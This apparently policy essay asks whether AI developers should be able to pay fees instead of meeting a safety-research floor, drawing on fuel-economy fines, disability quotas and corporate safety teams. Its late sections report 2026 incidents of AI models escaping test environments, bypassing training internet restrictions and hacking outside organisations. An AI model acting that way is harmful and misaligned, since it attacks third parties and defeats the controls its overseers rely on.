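American carmakers have lived for decades with a duty that they can pay to escape. Under the corporate average fuel economy (CAFE) rules, which followed the oil crisis of 1973, the new vehicles that a company sells in a year must reach a minimum average number of miles per gallon (mpg). For most of the rules' history, a company that fell short owed a fine of

$50 × (standard − company's average) × number of vehicles sold,

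later rising to $55. Apart from the number of vehicles, this has the same form as a fee for missing safety work. A company could also carry forward credits from a good year or borrow against future ones, in each case for up to three years.

*Evaluating U.S. Fuel Economy Standards* (Jacobsen 2012) found that carmakers fell into three groups. Toyota and Honda beat the standard without trying. BMW and Mercedes missed it every year from 1987 and paid a total of about $500 million in fines. Ford, General Motors and Chrysler would have missed it with the cars they wanted to build, but they adjusted their ranges to meet it almost exactly. Between 1990 and 2001, their car fleets averaged less than 0.2 mpg above the standard, with good years offsetting bad ones.

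BMW and Mercedes seem to have treated the fine as a price. Mercedes' cars averaged 3.29 mpg below the standard over the same years, which at $50 per mpg comes to about $165 a car, a small addition to the cost of a luxury saloon. The American companies' behaviour is harder to explain, because they faced the same fine but spent money to avoid it.

In Jacobsen's model, breaking the rule costs a company the fine, F, plus a fixed amount, H, for legal trouble, lost political influence and damage to its image. The company complies if complying costs less than F + H. If complying would cost $100 million and the fine would be $60 million, a company that complies must think the violation would cost it at least $40 million in other ways. H may be smaller for foreign companies, which need less political influence in Washington and may face fewer environmental lawsuits. Makers of fast cars may also have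 less of an environmental reputation to lose.

H is set to whatever value explains what the companies did. If GM's managers thought breaking the law was wrong, H would include their reluctance as well as the cost of lawyers, and the sales data could not separate the two. Jacobsen's results show that the American companies saw the fine as more than a price, but not that they had moral reasons for doing so.

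The fines also affected competition. When the American companies cut back on large, powerful vehicles to meet the standard, companies that paid the fine or already exceeded the standard built more of them. This protected the fine-payers' profits and undid some of the fuel savings. A safety floor that developers could pay to avoid could have a similar effect. If one developer moves researchers to safety and another pays a small fee to keep its own on capabilities, the developer that complied falls behind. Its leaders might then conclude that only fools do the safety work, and become less committed to it for economic reasons.

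### Did GM lose its scruples?

The division between American and European companies did not last. Writing for an advocacy group, Cooke observed in *Automakers Opt Out of Cleaning Up Their Vehicles…But at What Cost?* (2023) that for decades only luxury carmakers had chosen to pay. Then Fiat Chrysler, which later became part of Stellantis, paid $156.6 million for model years 2016 and 2017. According to Insurance Journal's *Stellantis, GM Pay $363M in Fuel Economy Penalties* (2023), GM paid $128.2 million for the same two years, its first fine in the 40-year history of the rules, and Stellantis paid $235.5 million for 2018 and 2019.

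The companies described these payments differently. Stellantis said that its penalty reflected performance from before the company existed and did not indicate its direction, much as a company would explain something embarrassing. GM described paying the fine as a way of obeying the rule, saying it might use credits and "payment of civil penalties to comply" with stricter standards.

Luxury carmakers paid for years without disgrace, then Chrysler's mass-market owner paid too, and then GM did. A norm may have worn away as each company saw others pay. Some evidence suggests that behaviour can spread this way. Koetz and Hudson (2025), in *The Influence of Formal and Informal Ethical Systems on Employees' Unethical Decisions*, asked 374 people whether a new manager would keep a gift from a supplier. What the manager's colleagues did with their own gifts affected the answers more than the company's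 code of conduct or its penalties did. Rival companies aren't colleagues, but GM's executives knew what Chrysler's owner had done.

Changed costs explain the same events at least as well. The standards had become stricter, so complying cost more. According to the environmental group NRDC, the fine stayed almost the same for more than 40 years, reaching $5.50 for each tenth of a mile per gallon in 1997. Inflation had therefore removed most of its value. A company that cared as much about the law in 2016 as in 1990 would have had a much stronger reason to pay the fine.

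GM may also have paid because its credits had become more valuable to keep. It had planned to cover its shortfall with them, but by the time it chose to pay instead, the regulator had raised the fine to $14 per tenth of a mile per gallon from model year 2019. Each credit GM kept for a later year could save it $14, while paying for 2016 and 2017 cost only $5.50. If GM could hold its credits long enough, paying the old fine made financial sense regardless of how its managers felt about it.

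To separate the two readings, a researcher would need companies whose gap between the cost of complying and the fine had not changed. If those companies also began to pay after their rivals did, costs would be a poor explanation. Even then, managers might have learned from GM that paying caused no trouble with customers or Congress. That would be a fall in H, much like the parents in Haifa learning that lateness had no serious consequences.

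The government also helped make the fine look like a price. The regulator suspended the $14 rate in 2017, and a court restored it the following year. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Clean Air Clean Cars* (2019), California, New York and 11 other states sued in August 2019 when the regulator tried again. By 2023 the regulator was forecasting that carmakers would pay more than $14 billion in penalties between 2027 and 2032 under its proposed standards, according to the Lincoln Daily News. A carmaker could reasonably conclude that officials expected it to pay.

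The Reuters reporter Shepardson found that Stellantis had paid another $190.7 million for 2019 and 2020 and still owed $459.7 million. The car news site EVMagz puts the company's total since 2018 at $773.5 million. In 2025 a tax and budget law signed by President Trump abolished the penalty from model year 2022 onwards.

Abolishing the fine is a weak test of whether any of the companies' old reluctance to break the law remains once the price is gone. Companies had already designed and sold their cars for the first few model years it covered, so the change could not affect how efficient those cars were. The efficiency of later models will reflect petrol prices, tariffs and other emissions rules as well as any remaining reluctance.

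The repeal did show that companies that earn money by exceeding a standard can lose that income. The electric carmaker Rivian said it could not complete $100 million of credit sales because the regulator had not processed the paperwork for 2022 and later years, according to Stocktwits' *Stellantis Racks Up Nearly $200M In 2025 Fuel Economy Penalties*. A developer that paid for part of its safety team by selling credits would face the same risk. If a new government abolished the buy-out price, the developer could have to cut safety work that it had once funded itself, even if its staff still cared about the work as much as before.

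### Quotas for disabled workers

Several European countries require employers to fill a minimum share of jobs with disabled people or pay a levy. This is the closest existing parallel to a payable safety floor, because the law sets a minimum and charges for each unit of shortfall. In Germany, employers with at least 20 jobs must fill 5% of them with severely disabled people. Since 2025, the monthly levy for each unfilled post has ranged from €155 for employers just below the quota to €815 for larger employers with no disabled staff.

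Under German law, paying the levy doesn't cancel the duty to hire disabled people, but many employers act as if it did. Roughly three in five employers covered by the quota pay something, and about a quarter have no disabled employees. A legislator who wanted developers to see payment as second best could include the same provision in a safety floor, but the German experience suggests that it would do little by itself.

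These figures don't show that the levy weakened anyone's sense of duty. An employer that pays may never have felt any, or may have found no suitable applicant. Measuring the levy's effect requires comparing employers that face it with similar ones that don't. This is possible in Austria, where the quota requires one disabled worker for every 25 others, so firms just below that size are exempt. Lalive, Wuellrich and Zweimüller (2013) compared firms on either side of the threshold and found that those at the threshold employed about 12% more disabled workers than they would have without the levy.

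The Austrian levy evidently increased the hiring of disabled people by more than any loss of goodwill reduced it, but we can't tell from the result whether any goodwill was lost. The result also covers only firms close to the threshold, most of which had few disabled employees to begin with. In other studies, the individuals who cut back were mostly those already giving a lot. The equivalent here would be an employer far above its quota.

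An official can also check that a company employs disabled workers by looking at their certificates and payroll records. Safety research has no equivalent records, so the same levy would tend to produce less real safety work at an AI developer and more relabelling of other work as safety research.

### Penalties for dangerous workplaces

Workplace safety rules are closer to a strict floor, because an employer fined for an unguarded machine still has to fit the guard. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared workplaces in high-hazard industries that California's safety agency had randomly chosen for inspection with similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces and the cost of injuries by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs.

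Penalties seem to be part of the reason. Tompa and colleagues (2016) reviewed research on the enforcement of workplace safety rules and found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without them have no effect. This is hard to reconcile with a general claim that penalties make companies care less and so behave worse. Koetz and Hudson's gift experiment suggests that clear rules may matter here. Punishment reduced the intention to break the rules when colleagues were breaking them and the code of conduct was explicit, but it could backfire when the code left the expected behaviour unstated. Safety regulations specify what an employer has to fix, whereas the daycare contracts in Haifa did not specify what would happen if a parent came late.

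Neither the injury figures nor the hiring figures measure motives. Injuries will fall even if an employer fits guards only because an inspector might return. Evidence of crowding out would have to come from hazards that inspectors don't look for. If injuries from those hazards rose after a fine while injuries from inspected hazards fell, managers would seem to have replaced their own judgement with the inspector's list.

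The research also compares inspected workplaces with uninspected ones, rather than comparing duties employers must perform with duties they can pay to avoid. It supports having a strict safety floor, backed by inspections and fines, over having no floor. It offers less support for a floor that companies can pay to avoid, since no employer in these studies could pay for permission to leave a machine unguarded.

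## What happens to a safety team when its firm can pay instead?

Research on fuel-economy fines and hiring quotas mostly treats a company as a single decision-maker. But an AI developer's safety team competes with other teams for researchers and chips, and letting the company pay instead of doing safety work would change the arguments the safety team can make. The option would probably help a safety team with no influence, but it could hurt one that already has influence.

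### What staff infer from their managers

A safety team's standing depends partly on its formal powers and partly on whether other staff expect management to back it. Psychologists study that expectation as safety climate, which is employees' shared impression of how much management really prioritizes safety. It differs from safety culture, which is about people's own attitudes and habits.

Dov Zohar, an Israeli psychologist, introduced the idea of safety climate in 1980. He found that employees of the same company tended to agree about its safety climate, and that inspectors rated safety programmes more highly at companies with a better climate. The employee impressions that mattered most were of managers' attitudes to safety and of how relevant safety was to production.

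Employees form these impressions by watching what happens when safety and production conflict. In Canadian HR Reporter's *Production often takes priority over safety*, Zohar says a company may hang a safety statement on the wall, but its workers hear about output and speed, and managers judge them on both. Zohar and Luria (2005) give the example of a supervisor who tells workers to ignore certain safety procedures whenever production falls behind schedule. His group can then develop a different climate from the rest of the company, whatever the official rules.

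Researchers have disputed how well safety climate predicts accidents. Cooper and Phillips (2004) wrote in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* that the field had struggled for 25 years to show a link between safety climate and safety performance. *The predictive validity of safety climate*, a study of 292 employees at three heavy-manufacturing sites, found support for such a link.

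It is also uncertain whether safety climate affects injuries or injuries affect climate. *Leading and lagging* (Payne et al., 2010), a study of plants that handle hazardous chemicals, distinguishes climate that predicts later incidents from climate that reflects earlier ones. A meta-analysis by Beus, Payne and colleagues, also from 2010, found that past injuries predicted a company's climate better than its climate predicted later injuries. Employees' view of management's commitment to safety was the part of climate that most reliably predicted injuries, and it seems to be the part a payment option would most likely affect.

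If a developer pays instead of doing eight of its 20 units of safety work so that its researchers can finish a product on time, its staff will probably draw the same conclusion as the workers whose supervisor waived the rules. But if it does all 20 units when it could have paid, they have good evidence that its leaders wanted the work done. They would learn much less if a strict floor required all 20, because the company would have no lawful alternative. A payment option therefore makes the safety climate depend more on leaders' choices, which is good for the team only if they choose well.

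### How a price could cap the team's budget

The developer in the earlier example has a floor of 20 units and a buy-out price of $5 million. Suppose its product managers want to borrow the people who do eight units of safety work. Under a strict floor, the head of safety can refuse because the law requires the work, though the product managers may still question her methods or her costs.

Under a payable floor, the finance department can ask what those eight units cost, including the product work that the same people could be doing. If they cost $7 million each, paying the fee of $5 million per unit saves the company $16 million. Finance can then set her next budget the same way. Any unit that costs more than the fee looks like waste, so $5 million becomes the most she can ask for per unit. She also has to defend each project by its cost per unit, which favours cheap research that is easy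 to count over an expensive investigation that may find nothing.

Committed researchers may leave after the company pays instead of doing their project. If losing them raises the cost of another unit of safety work from $4.5 million to $5.5 million, and that is more than the price of paying instead, the company will prefer to pay for that unit too, and the team will shrink again. Some of those who leave would continue safety research at a university or a rival, so the public would lose less than the company, but they would no longer take part in the company's discussions about whether to release a model.

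This argument's weak point is its assumption that finance would judge safety work by the price instead of by the company's own view of what the work is worth. If, before the law, a research director would have given up $8 million of other work for one more unit of safety work, the director should now be willing to give up $13 million, because that unit also saves a $5 million fee. The price caps the team's budget only if people stop counting the original $8 million.

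### How the same price could help a weak team

A safety team with no legal backing and no influence has less to lose from a buy-out option. Its company currently pays nothing for neglecting safety work, at least until something goes wrong. If the company had to pay $5 million for each unit of safety work it missed, a head of safety who could previously appeal only to principle could tell finance that a $3 million project supplying one unit would save the company $2 million.

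This may be the only kind of argument that works in some companies. *The Strength of a Weak State* (Dobbin and Sutton, 1998) quotes Jackall, who studied how employers handled workplace safety in the 1970s, as concluding that "productive return is the only rationale that carries weight" with corporate managers.

Both arguments can be right, but about different companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before the law one developer's leaders would give up at most $8 million of other work for another unit of safety work, and a second developer's leaders would give up at most $1 million. The law then sets a buy-out price of $5 million.

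| Most that leaders will give up for another unit of safety work | Before the law | If the price adds to their own view | If the price replaces their own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team with standing | $8 million | $13 million | $5 million |
| Team with none | $1 million | $6 million | $5 million |

The weak team gains in both cases. The strong team loses if its leaders let the price replace their own view, because they now refuse work costing $6 million or $7 million that they would once have approved. **A price can cap a team's budget below its old level only where leaders already valued safety work at more than the price.**

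These figures apply only up to the floor of 20 units. Beyond that, another unit of safety work saves no fee, so leaders who had come to rely on the fee as their reason for safety work would see no reason to continue. Leaders could also treat a strict floor as a target and stop once they reached it.

### Personnel offices after the civil-rights laws

In the 1960s and early 1970s, new laws gave American employers duties covering discrimination, workplace safety and employee benefits. Many employers set up new departments, though none of these laws required it. Dobbin and Sutton studied 279 employers and found that between the mid-1960s and the mid-1980s the share with a personnel office doubled to 70%. The share with a health and safety office doubled to over 30%, and 40% set up an equal employment office. New offices spread faster after the new federal measures and appeared first at the employers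 most exposed to government scrutiny.

According to Dobbin and Sutton, the specialists in these offices gained power because the laws were vague. Congress banned discrimination without defining it, and courts kept changing what they required of employers. Top managers therefore needed experts to interpret the law, and the experts exaggerated the risk of lawsuits to win a bigger budget.

The law's vagueness wasn't enough without enforcement. During the 1960s employers worried little about discrimination law because penalties were rare. Lawsuits under the main statute then rose from several hundred a year in the early 1970s to more than 5,000 a year by the end of the decade. Some companies also began to tie senior managers' pay to their record on affirmative action, which gave them a reason to support the new offices.

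This history supports the view that a legal cost can give status to a team that has none. But nobody in 1975 could say how much ignoring the equal-employment office would cost, so its head could plausibly warn of disaster. A head of safety couldn't do the same if the firm could buy its way out at $5 million a unit, because the finance department could look up the price.

A strict floor would also be fairly precise. Dobbin and Sutton contrast American law with French law, which required employers to reserve 3% of jobs for disabled people. French firms had a clear target, and they began to develop internal employment rules like those of American firms only shortly before 1998. A requirement to do 20 units of safety research resembles the French quota more than the American ban on discrimination. The head of safety could insist that the company meet the number, but would gain little of the authority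 that comes from interpreting an unclear duty.

Employers kept creating the American offices even when the Reagan administration cut back enforcement in the 1980s. By then the specialists were telling managers that the offices made the workforce more loyal and productive, and said little about the law. A safety team that grew because of a buy-out price might similarly survive the price's repeal if it had become useful in other ways, for example by making models more reliable for customers. But an office's survival doesn't show that anyone in the company cares more about its purpose.

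The legal sociologist Lauren Edelman took a less favorable view of the same period, describing many of the new offices and policies as symbolic structures. When a law doesn't say what compliance means, an employer can create an office that looks like compliance without changing much about whom it hires or promotes, and judges may later treat the office as evidence of fair treatment. In 1980, one management writer openly advised employers to set up a special office to signal that they were making every effort to comply.

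Edelman's work gives reason to worry about strict floors as well as payable ones. If a developer relabels engineers to meet a strict floor, its safety team will be large on paper, but many of its members will take orders from product managers. If the developer could pay instead, it would have less reason to relabel engineers, and its safety team might be smaller but more independent.

### Privacy officers in five countries

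Privacy officers are a useful comparison because they have had several kinds of legal backing. In *The Modern Privacy Function*, Mulligan and Bamberger report on almost a hundred interviews with privacy officers, regulators and other professionals in five countries, most of them held between 2008 and 2012. They were surprised to find that officers had the most power in Germany and the United States, whose privacy laws are very different. In *Privacy on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan (2024) note that both countries' rules were fairly ambiguous. In France and Spain, where rules were more detailed, companies tended to follow compliance procedures without making privacy part of everyday work.

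American privacy officers gained influence without a general privacy law. Bamberger and Mulligan, in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, attribute this to several outside pressures, including the Federal Trade Commission (the main consumer protection agency), campaigners, the press and a growing privacy profession. Companies had to work out what customers would find acceptable, and senior managers didn't know, so they deferred to the privacy officer. One officer's bosses asked for a wonderful privacy programme and left the officer to decide what that meant.

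In Spain, where fines were heavy, companies appointed officers mainly because they feared being fined, as a supporter of pricing would predict. But these officers were weak. They had smaller staffs and less contact with their boards than their German and American counterparts, and some complained that colleagues saw them as lawyers who only said no. One company's dashboard showed that it was complying with 82% of its obligations, and managers treated the remaining 18% as an accepted risk. An officer said that companies with ten million customers set money aside for fines as they would for a tax.

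The Spanish companies seem to have treated the law much as a developer might treat a buy-out price, but for a different reason. Many officers thought the rules were too dense for anyone to comply with fully, and suspected that consumer groups sometimes used privacy complaints to win compensation for something else. A developer could always avoid the buy-out price by doing the required work, so its staff would have less excuse for seeing the charge as arbitrary. The interviews also covered only a few large companies in each country, mostly ones with a good reputation for privacy.

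German law came closer to a strict duty. Any company with more than nine employees working on the automated processing of personal data had to appoint a data protection officer, who reported directly to management and whom managers couldn't punish for giving unwelcome advice. Yet many companies ignored the requirement because the authorities rarely enforced it. The duty gave the officers little power until several scandals and a new requirement to disclose data breaches made privacy failures public, which gave top managers something to fear.

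Powerful privacy officers often controlled an approval that other teams needed. One German privacy team had made itself part of the funding process for new software, so projects got no money until it approved them. A safety floor would not give a safety team that kind of power, whether or not the company could pay instead, because the floor governs the amount of research, not who approves a release.

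German companies could also hire an outsider as their data protection officer. Some preferred to do so because an outsider was easier to dismiss. Inside officers thought this arrangement was much less effective. At one multinational, a privacy officer in another country found out that the company had outsourced the German post only when he tried to contact his old colleague, and he didn't know the new officer's name. One case doesn't establish how common this is, but a developer that met its floor by funding outside research could similarly lose touch with the people doing the work.

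### Responsible-AI staff

Many technology companies employ people to check that their AI products are fair, transparent, private and safe. This work is called responsible AI, and *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of it published up to August 2025. In studies from 2019 to 2022, the work often depended on individual enthusiasts. Staff found biased results by chance or discussed them informally. One company told its staff to respond to public calamities, and ideally avoid them, rather than look for harmful bias.

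Studies since 2023 describe more dedicated responsible AI jobs and regular procedures. At some companies, keeping good records of how models perform now counts towards employees' performance targets. Colleagues outside these roles are also more likely than they used to be to know what responsible AI is and say that it matters.

But teams have not necessarily gained power as they have become more professional. More than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies give responsible-AI work less priority than other AI development, and Deng and colleagues found the same complaint in research from 2024 and 2025. Product teams set the deadlines and budgets that responsible-AI staff have to work within. Leaders push back when the work costs money or delays a launch. Staff often become discouraged, and some of their colleagues choose projects with more resources.

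These findings support the claim that committed people leave when their work is neglected, which is one step in the argument that a buy-out price would shrink a safety team. They don't show that payment causes the neglect. Most of these companies neglected the work without any option to pay instead, so a price of even a few million dollars a unit would have given their staff a financial argument they lacked for doing it.

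Law already gives safety teams something similar. Deng and colleagues found that staff commonly win support by warning of legal risk, and that laws have helped them do so even before taking effect, as the EU's AI Act did. In four surveys that compared different concerns, practitioners ranked privacy first, probably because companies have faced privacy laws for longer.

Incentives seem especially important for expensive work that one person can't do alone. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers working with generative AI, found that leaders' commitment and company policies were associated with most responsible practices. But incentives were critical for auditing, adversarial testing and bias testing, which need many people and a large budget. A safety floor would cover similar work. However, the study relied on managers' accounts of their own behaviour, and the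 incentives applied inside the company. A fee that head office paid from central funds might never affect the manager who decides whether to assign staff to a test.

Many staff told researchers that arguments based on profit were more likely to produce superficial compliance than real change. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) also notes that record-keeping often becomes a compliance task. A buy-out price would give a weak team a profit-based argument, which might win it a larger budget for work that counts towards the floor without getting anyone to act on its findings.

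Nearly all this evidence comes from people describing their own workplaces. Of the 161 studies, 106 relied on interviews and only two were controlled experiments. Staff in most support departments would probably say they had too little money, so the complaints alone don't show how badly companies neglect the work. Most of the studies also concern fairness, transparency or privacy in ordinary products. Researchers who study dangerous capabilities at a frontier developer may have more influence, because their employer's leaders often say publicly that the danger is real.

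### Strong teams and weak teams

There is better evidence that a legal cost helps a weak team than that a price would hold back a strong one. American personnel offices multiplied once lawsuits became common, Spanish companies appointed privacy officers because they feared fines, and responsible-AI staff use legal risk to win support. These teams all started with little or nothing. The argument that a price would cap a team's budget applies to companies that already spend more on safety than the price would justify. It rests mainly on reasoning, with some support from the Spanish companies that budgeted for fines.

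None of these studies follows a team whose employer first had to perform a duty and later could pay instead. They compare countries, or employers before and after a new law, and the laws differ from a safety floor in several ways. A developer that had worked under a strict floor and then gained the option to pay would provide direct evidence. If it began rejecting its head of safety's projects when they cost more than the buy-out price, though it had approved such projects before the strict floor, the price would be acting as a cap on safety spending.

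For a team with no standing, whether a strict floor is better than a payable one depends largely on enforcement. On paper, a strict floor gives the team more work, but the German officers had a strict duty behind them for years and gained little from it until failures became public. A fee that officials reliably collect could help such a team more than a strict floor they rarely enforce. A team with standing has more to gain from a strict floor, because its managers already take its advice seriously and the law would stop finance from asking each year whether to pay instead.

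A price can also help a safety team at first and limit it later. Suppose a developer builds up a neglected safety team because of a $5 million price, and after some years the team's results convince the leaders that another unit of safety work is worth $8 million to them. If finance still treats $5 million as the most that a unit can be worth, it will turn down work that the leaders would otherwise fund.

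## How strong is internal safety commitment at AI developers?

A payment option can weaken a developer's commitment to safety only if the developer has one. The record from 2023 to 2026 can be read in two ways. Many people at these companies may care about safety, but their concern gives way when it conflicts with a product launch or a rival's progress. Or the companies may do safety work mainly when an accident, a law or a competitor gives them a reason to. Many events fit both readings. If a company pauses training after an accident, its leaders may be thinking only of its reputation, or they may have cared about safety all along and learned something new. The most useful evidence comes from times when safety was expensive and nothing outside the company required it.

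### The 20% pledge

The closest thing to a voluntary minimum for safety work is a pledge OpenAI made in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than they are. OpenAI promised to dedicate computing power to the problem, amounting to "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team.

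Ten months later both men had left, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its remaining members elsewhere in the company. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never got close to 20%. It drew on the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and when it asked for extra chips between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

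The pledge was vague enough to leave OpenAI some defence. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the fourth. If it meant the last, OpenAI hadn't yet broken its promise when it disbanded the team. OpenAI also said in the announcement that many teams would contribute, so computing power used elsewhere might have counted. But it called the new team its chief research bet on the problem, and if it had intended to keep the promise, it would have had little reason to keep refusing that team's requests.

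The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it applied only to computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose a company has secured 100 units of computing power and promises 20 of them to safety. If it uses 100 units in the first year and doubles its use each year, it will use 1,500 over four years, and the promised 20 will be 1.3% of the total. A law requiring companies to devote at least 20% of their current computing power to safety would be far more demanding.

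When he resigned in May 2024, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Five of Kahn's sources said that the team found it harder to get computing power after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said that the team had been short from the start. The sources also said that Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to secure its share. If the five are right, much of the company's commitment depended on Sutskever's position, but if the other is right, there may never have been much commitment behind the announcement. Either way, OpenAI did not have the option of paying instead of doing safety work, so that option cannot explain what happened.

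The evidence that individual researchers were committed is stronger. Kahn reports that OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about this provision, OpenAI had never enforced it and he would fix it. Still, people who spoke out had reason to think they were risking a lot of money. At least six other safety researchers left in the months around Leike's resignation. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he quit because he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle the technology responsibly.

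### Reorganised teams and departing staff

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times since. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams. OpenAI had created the team in 2024 to promote its mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. In July 2026, the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left as OpenAI put its safety teams under a new vice-president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that this was the second time in less than two years that the company had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

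The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI says these staff all report to its head of safety. The dispute is partly about whether staff in different teams who report to the same executive still count as a team.

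These changes don't show that OpenAI did less safety work. Nobody appears to have lost a job when the company reassigned the Preparedness work, and safety staff who sit with other researchers may hear about a dangerous model sooner. But the nuclear industry's guidance favours independent safety units. A vice-president in charge of both research and safety has to settle conflicts between them, so the safety teams' standing depends heavily on that person's convictions.

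Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists more departures from OpenAI, including the head of ethics, who had been there less than a year, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams. Departures alone are weak evidence of disillusionment, because people leave for many reasons and OpenAI was also losing executives who didn't work on safety. But David Robinson, a leader on the safety team, wrote in *The Atlantic* that he had left because of the company's culture and its unsafe approach to development, according to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*.

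In October 2026 OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* gives both sides. OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. In an open letter, the three denied mishandling information outside established procedures and said their former colleagues were now afraid to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier.

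Outsiders can't judge the dismissals, because OpenAI says the breach went beyond what the letter describes but hasn't published the details. The fear could do harm even if the dismissals were justified. Korbak had been talking to outside safety evaluators after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and he believed company policy allowed these conversations. If OpenAI's staff no longer know which conversations with outsiders are allowed, the company will also learn less from any outside research it pays for.

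### Pledges and rivals

Anthropic's commitment to safety now depends partly on what its rivals are doing. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and removed its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

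Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has described a similar change of mind. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) quotes him as saying that he had dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots because he didn't want to "make Terminator real", but then concluded that it was happening with or without him, and now it was "pedal to the metal". If he is telling the truth, his sincere worry gave way to competition, but someone who had wanted to go fast from the beginning could tell the same story.

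Companies that would rather slow down together also face a legal difficulty. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that the possibility of antitrust action may deter developers from cooperating on safety, even if the cooperation would be lawful. When the heads of the leading companies endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, critics called their informal agreement a cartel, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. A legal floor would remove this difficulty, since companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal with each other.

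### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, staff published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Two months later, Amodei gave his essay almost the same title, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The staff letter came first, which suggests that the demand for a slower pace wasn't just something executives had thought up for the public. But the Hugging Face attack also happened that July, so the letter could equally have been a response to the attack or an expression of a long-held conviction.

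The companies took their own measures soon after incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists most of the incidents in the table below. Details of the August pauses come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Details of the September training pause come from the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

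| What happened | What the company did |
|---|---|
| 21 July: OpenAI says its models attacked Hugging Face | August: paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August |
| 30 July: Anthropic says its models hacked three organisations | August: moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks |
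| 20 September: an OpenAI agent gets round internet restrictions during training | By 25 September: paused other training and tool use for its most capable models |
| OpenAI researchers raise concerns about a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September: halted its release |

The first three responses fit the view that safety effort follows accidents, but they could still reflect commitment, since people who care about safety also act when something goes wrong. To tell the difference, we would need to know whether the effort lasted after public attention faded, and a few months is too short to show that.

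OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of commitment. Its own researchers had raised concerns, and its leaders acted on them before the model reached the public, which suggests that safety staff still had some influence after the reorganisations. However, OpenAI had paused its most advanced training only days earlier, so launching a new model that week would have been awkward.

Google's record fits the less flattering reading. KTVU reports that its Gemini model hacked into three companies in May during a test, and that Google disclosed this in September after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. Product launches also continued in the first days of October, when Anthropic released a cheaper model and OpenAI began rolling out a new version of ChatGPT. These launches show how little the chief executives' call for slower progress at the frontier affected ordinary business.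 That isn't necessarily hypocrisy, because a cheap model doesn't advance the frontier much.

### A delay with no incident behind it

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and not because of a particular incident (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects, mostly from teams that build and run its models. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

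Amodei referred to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Mathur notes that only a few months often separate the leading American companies, so if Anthropic was three months ahead of a rival, it gave up half of its lead by delaying. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to help research later ones, which slows work that could put it further ahead.

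This is limited evidence of a commitment to safety. Much of the extra effort went into protecting the company's algorithmic secrets and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), which even a company with no interest in public safety would want to keep from thieves. In the same essay, Amodei called for laws that would bind his rivals, and a company that expects such laws has something to gain from setting the example. Anthropic had completed its stock market listing eleven days earlier, raising $81 billion, so the news couldn't lower the price of the offering, though it now had shareholders who might object to the delay. Nearly all the details come from Amodei.

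Even so, the delay is the best evidence so far of a whole company's commitment to safety, because it was costly and no law required it. It also suggests that pledges are a poor guide to what a company will do. OpenAI promised a fifth of its secured computing power and apparently delivered much less. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause and nine months later delayed a model anyway.

Many safety researchers seem truly committed to safety, since some gave up jobs and risked money for it. The companies' commitment looks real in places, but it seems to depend on who is in charge, how recently something went wrong and how close the nearest rival is.

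### What would a price do to this commitment?

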